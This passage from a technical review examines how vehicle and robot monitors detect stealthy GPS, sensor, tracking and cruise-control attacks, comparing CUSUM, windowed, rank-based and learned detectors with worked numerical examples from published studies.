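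This also means that the test could not measure the main drawback of a long window, which is that clean readings from before an attack dilute the first false ones. It did not measure the main benefit either, because that appears only when the drift is too weak to show up in ten readings. The result supports a ten-second window for these recordings, but the designer would have to repeat the test for a slower attack or a car with a different receiver.

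### From the rover to an attacker who adapts

The datasets contain only two points where a continuous drive changes from genuine to spoofed GPS, and both papers use the same two. Sabir and colleagues therefore describe Dataset 3 as a case study. The three datasets together hold fewer than 52,000 genuine readings, too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 even if a detector raised no false alarms. At its chosen settings, the running-sum detector flagged 0.27% of the genuine readings in the Dataset 1 test, or about one every six minutes. With a stricter threshold it flagged none, but the average delay rose to 15.5 seconds.

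A full-sized car would also have a less accurate motion reference. A one-degree heading error makes the calculated sideways movement wrong by 1.7 cm per second at the rover's speed of 1 m/s, and by 35 cm per second at 45 mph. The detector would have to tolerate residuals that are much larger in metres and would need recalibration, which Sabir and colleagues expect for a different vehicle. They also warn that poor synchronization between GPS and the motion sensors can produce residuals unrelated to spoofing.

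Neither paper tests an attacker who knows the detector and keeps the residual small enough to avoid an alarm. Both exclude attacks that change the GPS and motion data together. To judge a detector against an attacker who adapts, researchers would need Urbina and colleagues' measure, the largest deviation an undetected attack can cause. The limit on the squared residual is easy to calculate for the running sum alone, but for the complete network they would have to search for the worst case, as Shen and colleagues did with Apollo's filter.

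## Monitors based on vehicle physics in robots and small vehicles

Learned detectors compare GPS with the vehicle's measured motion. A detector can also use the motor and steering commands to predict how the vehicle should respond, then check the sensor readings against that prediction. The main experiments with such monitors, from 2017 to 2021, used drones, small ground robots and model cars. One group proposed a monitor with a fixed window, another attacked it by keeping false data below the window's limit, and a third responded by replacing the window with CUSUM.

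### Control invariants

In a survey of attack detection for autonomous vehicles, Akowuah and Kong define a physical invariant as a property that always holds because a system follows physical laws. For example, a hovering drone must rise if all its rotors speed up equally. Choi, Lee and colleagues applied this idea to drones and ground rovers in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (2018). Their control invariants cover the vehicle's control software as well as its physics, because the software determines how the motors respond to an error.

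The invariants are linear equations that predict the vehicle's next state and output from its current state and the command. The designer estimates the coefficients from recorded missions. During a mission, the detector adds up the differences between predicted and actual output over a fixed window and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. *Out of Control* (Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman, 2019) gives the example of a 91-degree threshold for the total error in roll angle over 2.6 seconds. At 100 samples a second, this would allow an average error of 0.35 degrees per sample. The window keeps a brief gust of wind or a slight overshoot from setting off the alarm.

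Dash and colleagues attacked this monitor, and a similar one based on a Kalman filter, in simulators and on a real drone and rover. Small false readings that stayed within the limits pushed a drone more than 100 m off course on a 5 km mission without triggering an alarm. If the drift was steady, the drone's course was off by only about one degree. Other attacks intermittently delayed sensor data, and some rover missions took over 50% longer.

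They also attacked drones that were switching from flight to landing, and these attacks could make the drones crash. The models predict poorly during this switch, so a single threshold for the whole mission has to be loose enough for the least predictable moment. The attacker needed malicious code on the vehicle, which is much more access than a GPS spoofer has, and had to learn the detector's limits from several earlier missions. The same researchers reached the same conclusion with eight vehicle systems, three of them real, in *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques* (2020).

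### What a window loses when it resets

A monitor that adds up errors over fixed windows resets the total at the end of each window, so it can miss an attack that spans two windows. Suppose the normal error is 1 unit per reading and the alarm sounds if the total for a ten-reading window exceeds 20. False data then raise the error to 3 units for ten readings. If all ten fall in the same window, the total is 30 and the alarm sounds. If they begin halfway through a window, two windows each contain five false readings and five normal ones. Each total is exactly 20, so the alarm does not sound.

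A sliding window, which drops only its oldest reading each time, would catch this attack because at some point it contains all ten false readings. CUSUM would catch it too. With an allowance of 1.5 units and a threshold of 10, each false reading adds 1.5 to the sum, and the alarm sounds at the seventh, wherever the attack begins. If the attack had stopped earlier, each normal reading would have lowered the sum by 0.5, so the sum would have fallen gradually instead of being cleared at a reset.

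In a long attack the window edges matter less, because every window after the first contains only false readings. The detectors then differ in how much constant error they allow. In this example, both kinds of window allow 2 units per reading indefinitely, and CUSUM allows 1.5. An error of 1.9 units would never trigger the windows, but it would add 0.4 to CUSUM at each reading and set off its alarm after 26 readings. An error of 1.4 units would trigger none of the detectors.

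### SAVIOR: nonlinear physics and a running sum

In *SAVIOR*, Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020) replaced both the linear equations and the fixed window. They were apparently unaware of Dash and colleagues' attacks, since they write that they knew of no earlier work on stealthy attacks against drones.

Linear equations are a weakness because a drone's motion is not linear. The fraction of the rotors' thrust that holds the drone up equals the cosine of its tilt, so a tilt of 5 degrees reduces lift by 0.4% and a tilt of 30 degrees reduces it by 13%. A linear model of nearly level flight omits this loss, so it predicts poorly in sharp manoeuvres and the designer has to raise the threshold. SAVIOR instead uses 12 standard equations of motion for a drone and the bicycle model for a car. The designer has to estimate only a few constants, such as the drone's mass and the thrust of its rotors,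 once per drone.

A Kalman filter for nonlinear systems makes the predictions. For each sensor, a CUSUM adds up the absolute residuals, subtracting an allowance at each step. Quinonez and colleagues installed the detector on an Intel Aero drone and on a car they built on a model rally car's chassis. It used about 5% of the drone's processor time and 2% of the car's.

SAVIOR's researchers changed the sensor data in software instead of transmitting false signals. When they shifted the line that the car was following by half a metre, SAVIOR raised an alarm after 0.1 seconds. This error was sudden, so a test of single readings might also have caught it. In a better comparison, they added constant errors of different sizes to the drone's gyroscope readings. SAVIOR detected nearly all of these attacks with a false-alarm rate below 2%. Their version of Choi and colleagues' detector, with a three-second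 window, had a false-alarm rate of about 40% when set to detect nearly all of them.

Quinonez and colleagues also tested zero-alarm attacks adapted to each detector. In a 20-second attack on the altitude reading, the drone with the windowed detector crashed. With SAVIOR, the drone's altitude changed slowly and returned to the intended height after the attack. SAVIOR also did better on Urbina and colleagues' measure, which in this test was the largest deviation an undetected attack could cause in 35 seconds.

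These results do not show how much of the improvement came from CUSUM, because SAVIOR changed the model at the same time. The researchers did not test the linear model with CUSUM or the nonlinear model with a window.

The windowed detector may also have had an avoidable weakness. Quinonez and colleagues describe it as dividing the total squared error by the number of readings since the last reset, so the first average after a reset covers only one reading. If the detector checks the average after every reading, the designer needs a threshold that a single noisy reading rarely exceeds. An attacker can then keep every squared error at that threshold, so the window gives no more protection than a single-reading test.

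Wind caused false alarms in SAVIOR too. The drone's controller compensated for a simulated gust, but the detector's model did not include wind, so the drone's motion no longer matched its commands. Adding wind-sensor data to the model reduced the problem in simulation. The tests with the real drone had no significant wind, so they do not show how often gusts would trigger the alarm.

SAVIOR's success did not carry over to full-size cars, where it performed poorly against FusionRipper. Its predictions can follow a slow false drift because an equation for the car's motion limits how fast the position can plausibly change but does not provide an independent estimate of that position.

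Quinonez and colleagues left the response to an alarm for future work. In *PID-Piper*, Dash, Li and colleagues developed a method for continuing the mission during an attack. Ordinary controllers can overcompensate for false readings, so the researchers added a feed-forward controller, which calculates commands in advance instead of only reacting to errors. Their vehicles completed 83% of missions under attack and never crashed. With an earlier recovery method, vehicles completed 13% of missions, and 37% of missions ended in a crash or stall.

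### Attacks that escaped every method

CUSUM had less encouraging results in an earlier experiment with the Amigobot, a small wheeled robot. Sabaliauskaite, Ng and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of corrupted sensor data detection methods in detecting stealthy attacks*, tested CUSUM in simulation and on the physical robot. They used surge attacks, which introduce a large error at once; bias attacks, which add a constant error; and geometric attacks, which start with a small error that grows by a constant factor.

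Errors that grow geometrically are hard to detect with a cumulative test because most of the evidence arrives late. If the error doubles with each reading, the last reading contributes about half of the total. FusionRipper's errors also grow geometrically once GPS dominates the position estimate.

Sabaliauskaite and colleagues tried two versions of CUSUM, one with a fuller physical model than the other, and both missed some attacks. Five more methods improved detection, but some attacks escaped all seven methods and every combination of them. They attribute this to the large variation in sensor readings from one run to the next. If two normal runs can differ by as much as an attack changes the readings, a different way of adding up the residuals will not help, and the designer needs better predictions or another sensor.

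### Signs and ranks instead of sizes

A car's residuals can all be small and still have the same sign suspiciously often. Averaging the signed residuals, as in the earlier worst-case calculations, is one way to detect this. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo, 2020) uses two other tests, neither of which requires normally distributed noise.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the residuals in a window by absolute size, with rank 1 for the smallest, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative residuals separately. Without an attack, the two totals should be similar.

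Suppose that a car's sideways GPS residuals normally have a standard deviation of 50 cm, and that eight in a row are 12, 35, 20, 41, 8, 27, 16 and 30 cm, all to the right. None is larger than one standard deviation, and the squared values that a chi-squared test or CUSUM would use average only 0.27, against a normal average of 1. Both tests would treat these readings as unusually quiet. But if no other sensor corrects the position and the filter's gain is 0.1, the eight readings together move the estimate by 19 cm. The ranks show that something is wrong:

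| Residuals | Rank total, right | Rank total, left | Chance of a split at least this uneven without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight to the right | 36 | 0 | 0.8% |
| The 8 cm residual to the left instead | 35 | 1 | 1.6% |
| The 41 cm residual to the left instead | 28 | 8 | 20% |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test would raise an alarm in the first two cases. A small residual in the opposite direction hardly changes the result, but a large one makes the sequence look ordinary.

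An attacker could balance the ranks and still leave a pattern in the order of the readings, so the other test counts runs, which are unbroken series of increases or decreases. In random data the direction of change switches about two thirds of the time, because the middle of any three consecutive readings is the highest or lowest two times in three. *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* gives an example with 14 successive changes that form 12 runs. Random data would average 9.7 runs with a standard deviation of about 1.5, so 12 is high but not high enough for an alarm at a 5% rate.

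Bonczek and colleagues simulated two attacks on a ground robot's speed sensor. One pushed the residuals in one direction, and the other gave them a repeating pattern. The researchers set all the detectors to a 5% false-alarm rate, and the rank and runs tests used the last 100 readings.

| Test | Alarm rate, no attack | One-sided push | Repeating pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed ranks | 3.9% | 99.8% | 3.8% |
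| Runs | 4.9% | 5.1% | 100% |
| Single reading | 5.2% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| CUSUM | 3.4% | 3.6% | 5.0% |

Each of the new tests detected the attack it was suited to and missed the other attack. The alarm rates of the single-reading test and CUSUM stayed near normal in both attacks. In an experiment with a real robot, false heading readings led the robot into a forbidden area. The alarm rate rose for the new test suited to this attack, but the single-reading test did not respond.

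### Counting readings above the median

Both tests have to store the whole window. In *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks*, Bonczek and Bezzo (2020) proposed CUSIGN, a simpler detector that stores only a few running values. It compares the squared, scaled residual with its normal median. A counter goes up by 1 when the value is above the median and down by 1 when it is below, but never drops below zero. A second counter works the same way but goes up for values below the median.

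With a threshold of 3, three values in a row above the median take the counter from 0 to 3, which raises an alarm and resets the counter. Even without an attack, alarms occur on average once in 12 readings, so a single alarm is weak evidence of an attack. CUSIGN therefore tracks the alarm rate. If every value were above the median, the rate would rise from 8.3% to 33%.

In a simulation with a threshold of 2, the normal alarm rate was 16.7%, and the detector accepted rates between 9.9% and 23.5%. A persistent attack pushed the rates of both counters outside this range, while CUSUM's alarm rate stayed normal.

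Despite its name, CUSIGN ignores the direction of the residual because, like some other tests, it squares the residual. If false residuals had the usual mix of sizes but all pointed to the right, half of their squares would still be above the expected median. Neither CUSIGN nor a CUSUM of squared residuals would react, but the signed-rank test would.

*Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, the 2021 follow-up, presents a detector that checks how much the squared residual changes from one reading to the next and how often the direction of that change switches. In simulation, it caught two attacks that had left the alarm rates of the single-reading test, CUSUM and CUSIGN normal. But because it also uses squared residuals, it has the same blind spot. The paper describes its attacks as primitive examples, and neither was adapted to the new detector.

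### What an informed attacker can still do

Bonczek and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the signed-rank test. This attacker must keep the ranks balanced, so only some of the residuals can be large and point in the desired direction. For a long window, they calculated that this share is at most 1 − 1/√2, or 29%, which would limit the average push to 29% of what the single-reading test allows on its own. However, their calculation covers only one way of balancing the ranks, and the true maximum for this test is √2 − 1, or 41%. The test would therefore slow the worst-case attack by a factor of about 2.4, instead of 3.4.

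In the long run, a limit on the signed average is stricter than this. But with ranks, a single extreme reading has little influence, because the largest residual in a window of 100 has rank 100 whether it is 1 m or 50 m.

Bonczek and colleagues point out that a longer window can detect weaker patterns but responds more slowly. Their simulated robot produced 20 readings a second, so 100 readings took five seconds. A car that receives one GPS position a second would need 100 seconds, much longer than the average FusionRipper attack. It would have to use a shorter window, which would miss some weak attacks. Like the signed average, the tests assume independent residuals, so reflected GPS signals could cause false alarms.

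### From small robots to full-size cars

More recent work has applied similar ideas to full-size cars, at least in simulation. *Data-Driven Intrusion Detection in Vehicles* (Bian, Farsi and colleagues, 2024; conference paper online 2025) uses a small neural network instead of exact equations of the car's motion. The network learns to predict the car's acceleration 50 milliseconds ahead from its current motion and the driving commands. An unscented Kalman filter combines this prediction with the sensor readings. The filter handles nonlinear motion by passing a few sample states through the model.

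The paper calls its detector CUSUM with a sliding window, but in the terms used here it is a windowed test. It sums the residuals with their signs, so a persistent error in one direction can build up. But it also measures how much the residuals vary within the window, and it raises an alarm only if both the sum and the variation exceed their thresholds.

Bian and colleagues tested it in the Carla simulator with denial-of-service attacks, which repeatedly blocked a signal. For attacks on the driving commands, they compared it with an ordinary Kalman filter that used fixed equations:

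| Detector | Attacked readings flagged | Normal readings flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kalman filter | 42.9% | 36.4% | 0.48 |
| Unscented filter with neural network | 93.6% | 18.5% | 0.88 |

The improvement is large, but the new detector still flagged nearly one normal reading in five, and the researchers chose both thresholds to maximize F1 in these same simulations. The attacks were also abrupt. A signal that repeatedly disappears and returns makes the residuals vary widely, which helps meet the detector's second condition. A gradual attack with a constant bias would increase the sum but not the variation, so the detector might never raise an alarm.

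The neural network could make this worse because it keeps learning while the car drives. Its learning rate is highest when the residual is zero and falls towards zero as the residual grows, which largely stops it from learning during an obvious attack. During a gradual attack the residuals stay small, so the network would keep learning from the false data and could come to treat it as normal. Bian and colleagues name false data injection, which includes gradual attacks, as a possible extension of their work.

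A detector can also balance early warning against false alarms with an adaptive window, which is long while the vehicle is far from danger and shorter when little time remains to respond. Suppose that GPS residuals arrive once a second with a standard deviation of 50 cm, and that the detector raises an alarm when their signed average is more than three standard errors from zero. A window of 36 readings can detect a constant residual of about 25 cm, while a window of nine takes a quarter of the time but needs a residual of about 50 cm.

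When the detector shortens its window from 36 readings to nine, it also has to check the earlier groups of nine stored readings that it had skipped. An earlier error that lasted for nine readings may not have stood out in the average of 36, and the detector will miss it if it checks only the latest nine.

The choice of window depends on an estimate of how close the vehicle is to danger, and a GPS attack can falsify that estimate. During the attack, the estimated position stays near the centre of the lane, so a detector that relied on it would keep using the long window when it most needed the short one. It would have to measure the distance to the edge with an independent reference, such as a camera.

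## Small errors in the position and speed of other road users

An attacker can falsify the car's readings of other road users without altering its estimate of its own position. The car then stays in its lane but brakes for a vehicle that is not cutting in, or brakes too late for one in its way. In the published attacks on object tracking, errors add up over only about three frames, so a detector has little time to collect evidence. In cruise control, false readings can last much longer, but their effect on the gap to the vehicle ahead usually levels off.

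### How a tracker turns boxes into motion

A neural network finds the objects in each camera image or LiDAR scan and draws a box around each one. These boxes show where objects are but not how they move, so a tracker links them across frames. For each tracked object, a Kalman filter predicts the position and velocity in the next frame. The tracker then matches each new box to an object, usually by how much the box overlaps the object's predicted position.

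The filter never measures velocity from the boxes directly. It infers velocity from the residual between the new box and the prediction:

new velocity = old velocity + G × residual

Suppose boxes arrive ten times a second and the filter moves its position estimate halfway towards each new box. Suppose also that G is 1.5, so a residual of 1 m changes the velocity estimate by 1.5 m/s. A car is driving straight ahead in the next lane, and three boxes in a row are 0.5 m too close to our lane.

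| Frame | Residual | Position error | Sideways velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 m | 0.25 m | 0.75 m/s |
| 2 | 0.18 m | 0.41 m | 1.01 m/s |
| 3 | −0.01 m | 0.51 m | 0.99 m/s |

The position error never gets much larger than the error in the boxes. But the tracker now estimates that the car is moving sideways at 1 m/s, and software that predicts its path two seconds ahead will put it 2.5 m to the side, in our lane. The residual has almost disappeared because the prediction already includes the false motion, so a test of single residuals is most likely to detect the attack in the first frame.

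If correct boxes then return and the tracker matches them to the same object, the velocity error falls below 0.1 m/s in one frame. If the matching fails, nothing corrects the false velocity, and the car's tracked position keeps drifting until the tracker deletes the track.

Other road users are harder to predict than the car itself. The car knows its own steering and braking commands, but another driver may change lanes at any moment. A check on the residual has to allow for such moves, so it cannot be very strict.

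### Moving a tracked car with a few false boxes

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) presented the first attack on detection and tracking together. Earlier attacks tried to make an object disappear from the detector's output, but trackers keep an object through missed detections. With the settings Jia and colleagues took from earlier work, a tracker keeps an object for 60 frames after its last matching box, or two seconds of video at 30 frames a second. To erase the object reliably, an attack would have to fool the detector in more than 98% of frames, and no attack at the time came close to that rate.

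Their attack instead replaces the real box with one slightly to the side. The false box must be close enough to match the tracked object but far enough away to give it a false velocity. When the correct box returns, it no longer overlaps the prediction enough, so the tracker treats it as a new object. The tracker accepts a new object only after it has appeared in six frames, so the real car is missing for 0.2 seconds. Its old track can continue to drift for up to two seconds.

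The researchers tested this on 20 video clips from the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset, which they picked by hand from a random sample of 100. In half the clips, the attack aimed to make a parked car appear to move into the road, and in the other half it aimed to make a car ahead appear to leave the road. The attack needed two or three consecutive frames on average. With three frames it succeeded nearly every time, whereas an attack that only hid the object succeeded in at most about 25% of cases until it had lasted as long as the tracker's memory.

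The attack lasts three frames, or a tenth of a second at 30 frames a second, but the error keeps growing afterward because the false velocity carries the tracked car further from its real position. Jia and colleagues tested the attack only digitally, and counted it as a success if the real box no longer matched any tracked object. They did not test whether a car would brake or crash, or whether a separate check of consistency over several frames would catch the attack. A false cut-in that lasts two seconds seems more likely to affect driving than a car that is missing for 0.2 seconds, although at a closing speed of 30 m/s the gap shrinks by 6 m even in that time.

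### Delaying a collision warning

Many ordinary cars have a forward-collision warning, which alerts the driver to brake. In *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems*, Ma, Sharp and colleagues (2020) attacked one in the Carla simulator. Its Kalman filter combined camera and radar readings of the vehicle ahead. The attacker knew the filter's settings but could change only the camera readings.

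In the first scenario, a car driving at 27 m/s comes up behind one driving at 17 m/s. Without an attack, the driver sees the red warning, reacts after 1.2 seconds and starts to brake 14.6 m behind the other car. Braking takes up 12.8 m of that gap, so the cars do not collide. The attack suppresses the first ten red warnings, which last half a second in total. The driver then starts to brake only 9.6 m behind the other car, too late to avoid a collision.

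An attack that began with the first red warning suppressed all but one of the ten. When it started 1.25 seconds earlier, it suppressed all ten, and the sum of the squared changes to the readings fell by 38%. Starting even earlier brought no further benefit. In the second scenario, which used false warnings to make the driver brake in front of a following car, the attack failed without preparation but caused a rear-end collision with 1.25 seconds of preparation.

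Errors therefore accumulate in this filter for only about a second, because the radar keeps correcting them. Ma and colleagues also limited how much the attacker could change each reading. A lower limit forced the attack to start earlier, as expected of a gradual attack. But when the limit was about a fifth below the level needed for full success, the attack changed none of the ten warnings, even with nearly five seconds to prepare.

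The attack required large changes to the camera readings. The warning turns green only when the filter's estimate shows the car ahead pulling away. If the filter gives camera and radar equal weight and the radar correctly measures a closing speed of 10 m/s, the camera has to report that the car is pulling away at 10 m/s, an error of 20 m/s. In the simulation, full success required changes of nearly that size. A simple comparison of camera and radar should reveal such a contradiction in a single frame. Ma and colleagues did not test the attack against this comparison or a cumulative test. The attacker only had to keep the readings within a physically possible range and leave the earlier warnings largely unchanged, which hid the attack from the driver but not necessarily from a detector.

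### Camouflage that looks different from each angle

Both of these attacks need false data that change from frame to frame. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, showed that a fixed pattern on a vehicle, even a parked one, can have a similar effect. As another car drives past, the angle between its camera and the pattern changes, and the detector's error changes with it. The patterned vehicle's apparent position then shifts a little further in each frame, as if it were starting to cut in.

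The researchers rendered the camouflage onto vehicles in recorded camera images from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and selected 220 scenarios with a suitable vehicle and enough change in viewing angle. They tested three camera-based detectors, followed by two combinations of tracking, prediction and planning software. For the two most common types of scenario, they designed each pattern on one set of scenes and tested it on others. On average, the vehicle's apparent position was off by 12 cm in the first frame, 29 cm in the second and 52 cm in the third. In 71% of cases, the error grew with every frame.

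Half a metre is less than many cars drift within a lane, but the prediction software projected the apparent motion forward, and the predicted path was wrong by about 3 m on average. The planner braked hard, at 3 m/s² or more, in 55% of cases with one software combination and 62% with the other. The highest rate, 87.5%, comes from only eight scenarios, in which Ju and colleagues tested the pattern on the same scenes they had designed it for.

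Within the three frames, the error grows steadily, and the tracker turns this growth into velocity. The growth itself seems to matter, and the size of the final error is a poor guide to the danger. Without the requirement that the shift increase evenly, the final error for one detector fell only from 68 to 51 cm, but the rate of hard braking fell from 57.5% to 26.7% with one software combination and from 65.0% to 41.7% with the other. Another version had a smaller final error, 43 cm, and still caused hard braking in almost half of cases.

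The attack worked badly on detectors it was not designed for. The largest average error on those detectors was 13 cm in the third frame, compared with 43 to 68 cm on the intended detector. An attacker would need to know which detector the car uses, or have a close copy. Ju and colleagues did not test the attack physically. They used recorded drives, so the car carrying the camera could not respond to the false motion.

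They mention sensor fusion and checks of consistency over time as possible defences but tested neither. A check that only tests whether the motion is physically plausible would probably fail, since the attack imitates an ordinary lane change. Adding LiDAR should help more, because the camouflage affects the camera image but not the distances that LiDAR measures. Radar is less suitable because it directly measures only speed towards or away from the sensor, and the false motion is mostly sideways.

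### False data from another car

Cars can also use collaborative perception, sharing what their sensors detect so that each can see past obstacles. A car usually sends a feature map, a grid of numbers that its neural network has calculated from the LiDAR scan. The receiving car merges the maps and then looks for objects. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, studied an attacker who sends a slightly altered map under a valid identity, which message authentication does not prevent.

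Earlier attacks of this kind added or removed whole vehicles, and defences check for such large contradictions. The new attack shifts the perceived position of an existing vehicle by at most 0.5 m per frame over three frames, about 0.3 seconds. If a car 1.8 m wide is shifted sideways by 0.5 m, the original and shifted boxes seen from above still share 57% of their combined area, so most comparisons count them as the same object.

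Zhang and colleagues put the cumulative tracking error at about 1.4 m. This is probably the sum over three frames, not how far out of place the vehicle appears, because each false position has to stay within 0.5 m of the true one. The prediction software then enlarged the error to between 3 and 5 m. In simulated driving data, the predicted path came within 3 m of the victim's car in 19 to 50% of scenarios, depending on the software and what the attacker knew about it. In real recordings, it did so in only 7 to 11%.

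A simulated car reacting to the false data braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs and on average lost half its speed within a second. In another test, the attack made a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the lane, and the car braked dangerously late in 4 of 10 runs.

#### What PoseGuard detected

The existing defences mostly failed. One defence, which compares the areas each car classifies as occupied, detected 5 to 13% of the attacks on driving sequences, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Two defences that compare whole feature maps did little better than chance, because the attack alters less than 0.1% of the map and the unchanged part dilutes the difference.

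PoseGuard, the researchers' defence, examines only the part of the map around one object. It first selects objects whose predicted paths come close to the car's own, then checks whether the merged data and the car's own sensors put the object in the same place. If the positions differ, it compares the feature maps from the different cars within that object's box and raises an alarm if the difference is larger than in 95% of clean cases. The published detection rates apply only to this last comparison and assume that the earlier steps have selected the right object.

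PoseGuard detected 58 to 84% of the attacks on simulated driving sequences and about half of those on real recordings. In single frames, where the shifts were up to 2 m, it did better, except against one variant of the attack:

| Attack on a single frame | Moved the object as intended | Detected by PoseGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack, simulated data | 75–94% | 96–99% |
| Full attack, real recordings | 76% | 80.5% |
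| Without amplification, simulated data | 42–68% | 9–15% |
| Without amplification, real recordings | 58% | 9% |

The full attack amplifies its false features so that they outweigh the data from honest cars, and PoseGuard mainly detects this amplification. Without it, the attack succeeds less often but is much harder to detect. On the real recordings, the success rate falls by 18 percentage points and the detection rate falls from 80.5% to 9%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and write that PoseGuard reduces the attacker's options but is not a certain cure. They did not report how the unamplified variant performs over a driving sequence.

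PoseGuard judges each frame separately. MATE, the only defence in the comparison that has a memory, keeps a trust score for each car and updates it over time. It detected no more than 5% of attacks, because the shifted vehicle remained plausible and the trust scores hardly changed. But Zhang and colleagues report this result with the single-frame tests, so it is weak evidence of how well a defence with a memory could detect a longer attack.

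Combining results from even three frames can improve detection if the check on each frame is good. Suppose the check flags 70% of false frames and 5% of clean ones, and the results are independent. An alarm requiring two flags in three frames would catch 78% of attacks and reduce false alarms to 0.7%. Without amplification, the check flags only about 12% of false frames, and the same rule would catch 4% of attacks. A cumulative test could eventually distinguish 12% from 5%, but it would need hundreds of frames to do so with few false alarms, and the attack lasts only three.

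### False gaps in cruise control

Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance to the vehicle ahead, and its readings can be wrong for a long time without any visible effect on the steering. Wang, Shang and Stern (2024), in *Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Control Vehicles*, used a standard model in which the acceleration depends on the gap and on the relative speed, meaning how fast the vehicle ahead is pulling away:

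acceleration = 0.05 × (gap − desired gap) + 0.10 × relative speed

The desired gap in metres is 21.5 plus 2.5 times the speed in metres per second, which is 71.5 m at 20 m/s. If the sensor overstates every gap by 10%, the car moves closer until the reading is 71.5 m and the real gap is 65 m. In the same model, a relative speed reading that is constantly 0.5 m/s too high brings the car just 1 m closer. Because the controller settles at a new distance when the error is constant, the attacker has to keep increasing the error to keep closing the gap.

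However, the effect of the error can grow from one car to the next. When the first car in a line slows a little, each following car may slow slightly more than the one before, until traffic further back stops. In the model with its published settings, the speed waves that grow most are amplified by 21% per car even without an attack. If the sensors exaggerate the gap by 20%, the cars react more strongly to every change in distance, and the amplification rises to 29%. A speed change of 0.5 m/s at the front then grows to about 6 m/s after ten cars, compared with 3 m/s without the false readings.

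Wang and colleagues simulated 40 vehicles on a circular road. Eight had cruise control and four were under attack. Exaggerating the measured gap to the car ahead made the attacked cars follow more closely, which produced more stop-and-go waves but also let more traffic through. Understating the gap reduced the road's capacity. Errors in relative speed changed the waves but had almost no effect on capacity. The researchers treated an attack as subtle if the car still responded sensibly to changes in gap and speed, but they did not test the attacks against a detector.

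Slight random errors have much less effect. In *Detecting stealthy cyberattacks on adaptive cruise control vehicles* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2023), road capacity hardly changed when false gaps and relative speeds varied randomly around the true values. The errors largely cancelled out, unlike those of a gradual attack. Random changes to the acceleration command were more harmful. When every car had cruise control and half were under attack, capacity fell to 750 vehicles an hour. The paper gives normal capacity as 1,100 in one place and 1,250 in another.

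#### Errors in the car's own speed

The desired gap also depends on the car's own speed, and a Kalman filter often smooths that reading. As with position, smoothing only delays a constant error. Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu (2026), in *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems*, calculate how far false speeds can push the estimate before the car breaks its safe-distance rule:

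safe distance = h × speed + speed² / (2a)

Here h is the time allowed for reaction and a is a comfortable rate of braking. With h = 2 s and a = 3.4 m/s², the safe distance at 25 m/s is 142 m. If the estimated speed is 1 m/s too low, the car aims for 133 m instead, so the loss is limited, as it is with a false gap.

Ben Othmane and colleagues focus mainly on overstated speeds, and cite an earlier simulation in which a high false speed consistently led to a collision and a lower one did not. The formula alone does not explain the collisions, since an overstated speed lengthens the safe distance and should make the car brake. As a defence, they propose a learned detector that triggers emergency braking. They prove that it can preserve the safe distance, but only if it is accurate and fast enough. A false alarm would cause an emergency stop in traffic.

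#### Checking the gap over several seconds

Li and colleagues tested a detector that uses several seconds of data. They trained a neural network to reproduce normal sequences of speed, gap and acceleration, and treated sequences it reproduced badly as suspicious. They tried windows of 2 to 12 seconds, and accuracy was highest, at 91%, with 6 seconds. The detector found every attacked sequence at every window length, so the differences in accuracy come entirely from false alarms. If the test contained equal numbers of normal and attacked sequences, which fits the published figures, the detector flagged about 18% of normal sequences at 6 seconds and 23 to 33% at the other lengths above 4 seconds. Because the detector caught every attack even with the shortest window, the test cannot show whether a longer window helps against weaker attacks.

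A simpler check is possible because radar measures both the gap and the relative speed. If the car ahead is pulling away at 0.1 m/s, the gap should grow by 1 m in ten seconds. Suppose an attacker falsifies only the gap, increasing the error by 0.1 m every second. At ten readings a second, each reading is wrong by 1 cm more than the last, which no single-reading test would detect if the typical error is 25 cm. But the detector can use the relative speeds to calculate how much the gap should have changed, and compare that with the measured change. With a typical error of 0.2 m/s in each speed reading, the disagreement exceeds three standard errors after about 13 seconds.

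A designer could combine this with a chi-squared test on each reading, which would catch a sudden jump of several metres, and with a CUSUM that keeps the direction of the disagreement. The combination would still miss an attacker who falsifies gap and relative speed consistently. It would also miss an attack proposed in *On the Security of Networked Control Systems in Smart Vehicle* (2020), which lowers the desired gap and leaves the sensor readings correct. To catch that attack, the detector would have to check the controller's settings.

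### Adding up evidence from learned perception

Cumulative tests can cover other vehicles as well as the car's own sensors. *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (2016) proposes a separate CUSUM test for each vehicle that approaches an automated intersection. The detector calculates which positions and speeds the vehicle could have reached since the last reading and checks the new reading against them. After an alarm, either people or a fail-safe controller takes over the driving.

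For cameras and LiDAR, it is hard to decide which errors are ordinary. A neural network's errors rarely follow a normal distribution, so the usual chi-squared thresholds do not apply. A conformal martingale avoids this problem by comparing each new frame with a collection of clean ones.

The designer first chooses a score for how unusual a frame is, for example the sideways distance between a car's position in the camera image and in the LiDAR scan, and records it for many clean frames. While driving, the monitor calculates p, the share of clean scores at least as high as the new one. A score that only one clean frame in ten reaches has a p of 0.1. The monitor then updates a running value M, which starts at 1:

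new M = old M × 0.5 / √p

A p of 0.01 multiplies M by 5, a p of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p of 1 halves it. On clean data, all values of p are equally likely and the average multiplier is exactly 1. This makes M a martingale, a quantity that does not rise or fall on average. The chance that M ever reaches 1,000,000 on clean data is therefore at most one in a million.

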